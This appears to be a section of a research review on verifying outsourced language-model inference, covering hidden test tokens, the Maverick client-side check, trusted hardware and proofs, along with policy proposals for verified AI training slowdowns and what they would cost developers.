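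Three test tokens add only 3% to the work for a 100-token prompt, and a provider trying to guess their positions would face 176,851 possible placements. It has a better chance of escaping detection if it just skips a few tokens. If it leaves out one of the 103 at random, it goes undetected 97% of the time but saves hardly any work. If it leaves out half, it goes undetected about one time in eight.

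The check adds little work, but the encryption it relies on adds a lot. With one encryption method, the whole process was about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge prover for a single pass through Llama-2-7B. Pal and colleagues say such provers are thousands of times slower than plain inference, so their own method is probably still hundreds of times slower. They used zkLLM, from 2024, as their reference for zero-knowledge provers, and the newest provers are much faster. Test tokens therefore make sense mainly for users who would pay for encrypted prompts anyway.

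### Leaving the small steps to the client

Maverick, a system from Yale (unrelated to the Llama model of the same name), adds almost no work for the server. The server computes the matrix products, which make up most of a language model's computation, and sends the results to the client. The client does everything else, including attention and the activation functions, and has to check each matrix product without repeating it.

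Suppose the server claims that y = Mx, where M is a public matrix with *m* rows. The client could combine all the rows with random weights and test the resulting equation, but combining them takes as much work as computing Mx. Combining just *t* random rows is much faster, but the test then misses a single wrong entry in y with probability 1 − *t*/*m*, which is 98% when *m* = 5,120 and *t* = 100.

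*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an error-correcting code. Encoding the rows in advance spreads any error in y across many positions. If the error reaches, say, at least a fifth of them, 100 random checks all miss it with probability at most 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. The encoding depends only on the public weights, so anyone can verify it. The client can also have the server combine the encoded rows, then check the result in the same way.

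With Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, a laptop without a separate graphics card received and checked 7 to 15 tokens a second, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU received and checked 24 to 33. FlashProve needs almost a minute to prove one token from the same model. Maverick also preserves the model's accuracy better than Sable does. Only the matrix products need exact integers, and the client converts back to floating point between them, so perplexity changed by at most 0.2% in tests on three models.

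These advantages depend on public weights and a fast connection. By a rough count, a 32-billion-parameter model produces 4.6 million matrix results per token, or 18 megabytes before compression. The tests used a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which could carry the uncompressed results for about seven tokens a second. Maverick can also hide the prompt from the server, but the two machines must then exchange messages for every matrix product, which is practical only over a very fast link.

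*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a method that hides the prompt by dividing the work between two servers. Each server does no more work than an ordinary run of the model would take, and the client needs 179 megabytes of storage for a model that would otherwise take up 140 gigabytes. The client can detect wrong answers, but its prompt stays private only if the servers don't collude.

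| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the checker | Can the weights stay secret? | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 50 to 94 times the original run | About 20 seconds on a processor | Yes, with FlashProve | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Re-running | Almost none | One pass through the model | Only in a secured facility | Whoever re-runs the model |
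| Trusted hardware | Little | Checking a signature | Yes | The chip's designer, maker, key managers and physical protection |
| TOPLOC | Almost none | One pass through the model | No | That small differences are harmless |
| Random paths | Milliseconds | A few sums per layer | Not completely | That the provider cheats only by swapping models |
| Hidden test tokens | Probably hundreds of times the original run, mostly for encryption | Comparing a few scores | No | Whoever prepared the correct scores |
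| Maverick | Almost none | All steps except matrix products, plus a large download | No | Nobody, if it checks the public encoding |

For open-weight models, a customer has little reason to pay for a full proof. For secret models, the practical alternatives to a proof are trusted hardware and a secured facility, and both require people to trust equipment or guards.

### What the policy proposals ask for

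None of the main proposals for verifying AI development requires a proof of every answer. Anthropic describes proofs of inference only as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. It also mentions internal security, which could give a company its own reason to pay for some proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proofs could help developers detect insiders who tamper with a deployed model.

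Cankaya prefers re-running computations in isolated facilities, but would adopt zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to become the better option. Both methods would check random samples. Cankaya also argues that verifying totals, such as the amount of computation used for training, is too coarse to catch secret development, so inspectors need evidence that identifies each pass through a model.

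*AI 2040* proposes a plan for an international slowdown that starts by verifying only inference and adds verified training later. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that inspectors would confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models, using re-runs of samples or zero-knowledge proofs. The scheme would also include a way to account for undeclared computing. This could support a global pause in training. Verifying training is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue within agreed limits.

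Lui thinks inference-only verification has some use but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. One difficulty is that the boundary between training and inference is unclear. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of outputs, which looks like ordinary inference until someone trains on them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained model before anyone could fully copy it elsewhere. They could also recompute outputs to leave almost no room for smuggling training data out of the building. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such measures.

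*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a scheme without cryptographic proofs. Each company would log all the GPU-hours it uses, classify them by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Companies would then limit the share used to make AI more capable. Logging should add little overhead compared with proving, but rivals would have to trust the auditor. The auditor would also have to find any chips that a company left out of its log, which proofs of inference would not reveal either.

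### Tolerable costs and rivals

How much overhead a developer will tolerate depends on the alternative. A company whose rivals prove nothing might refuse to add even 5% to its bill. But a blogger who writes as David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen. Even checks that added 50% to the computation would be much better than a shutdown, because two-thirds of the computing power would still do useful work.

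The proposals also leave open who should pay. A customer who needs proof of a particular answer could buy it for a few cents, without raising prices for anyone else. If a regulator chose and paid for the sample, it would spend about $7,000 a year on 299 proofs a day for a model of the size Sable can handle. Small companies would then not bear a larger burden than big ones, though every company would still have to pay to serve a provable version of its model.

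Companies would find these burdens easier to bear if their rivals faced them too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

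In Larsen and Dean's example, serving customers takes 19% of a company's computing power. If proving a reply took 50 times as much computation as serving it, proving one reply in a thousand would use about 1% of the total, or three to four days' work for all the company's machines each year. Integer serving, with the 70% slowdown measured for Sable, would take another 13%, or about seven weeks' work. Lost machine time is not the same as a delayed model, but these figures suggest that competitors would worry more about serving a provable model than about proving a small sample of replies.

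A national law could impose the same costs on every domestic company, but not on foreign rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks of AI very small. Lifland believes that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. A trusted auditor or trusted chips may be enough within one country, but rivals in an international agreement would have more reason to pay for proofs because neither side would accept the other's word or hardware.

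Expectations about future costs differ as well. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the gap between proving and running a model has been closing for two years, and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. But real-time proofs could still be expensive. The overhead factor would have to fall from 50 to 0.1 for proofs of every reply to add only 10% to the inference bill.

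Incremental improvements are unlikely to achieve this. In a profile of Sable, committing to values took 17% of the proving time, so even if every other step took no time, proving a reply would still cost about 8.5 times as much as generating it. A company that spent 1% of its inference bill on proofs could then prove one reply in 850, compared with one in 5,000 today.
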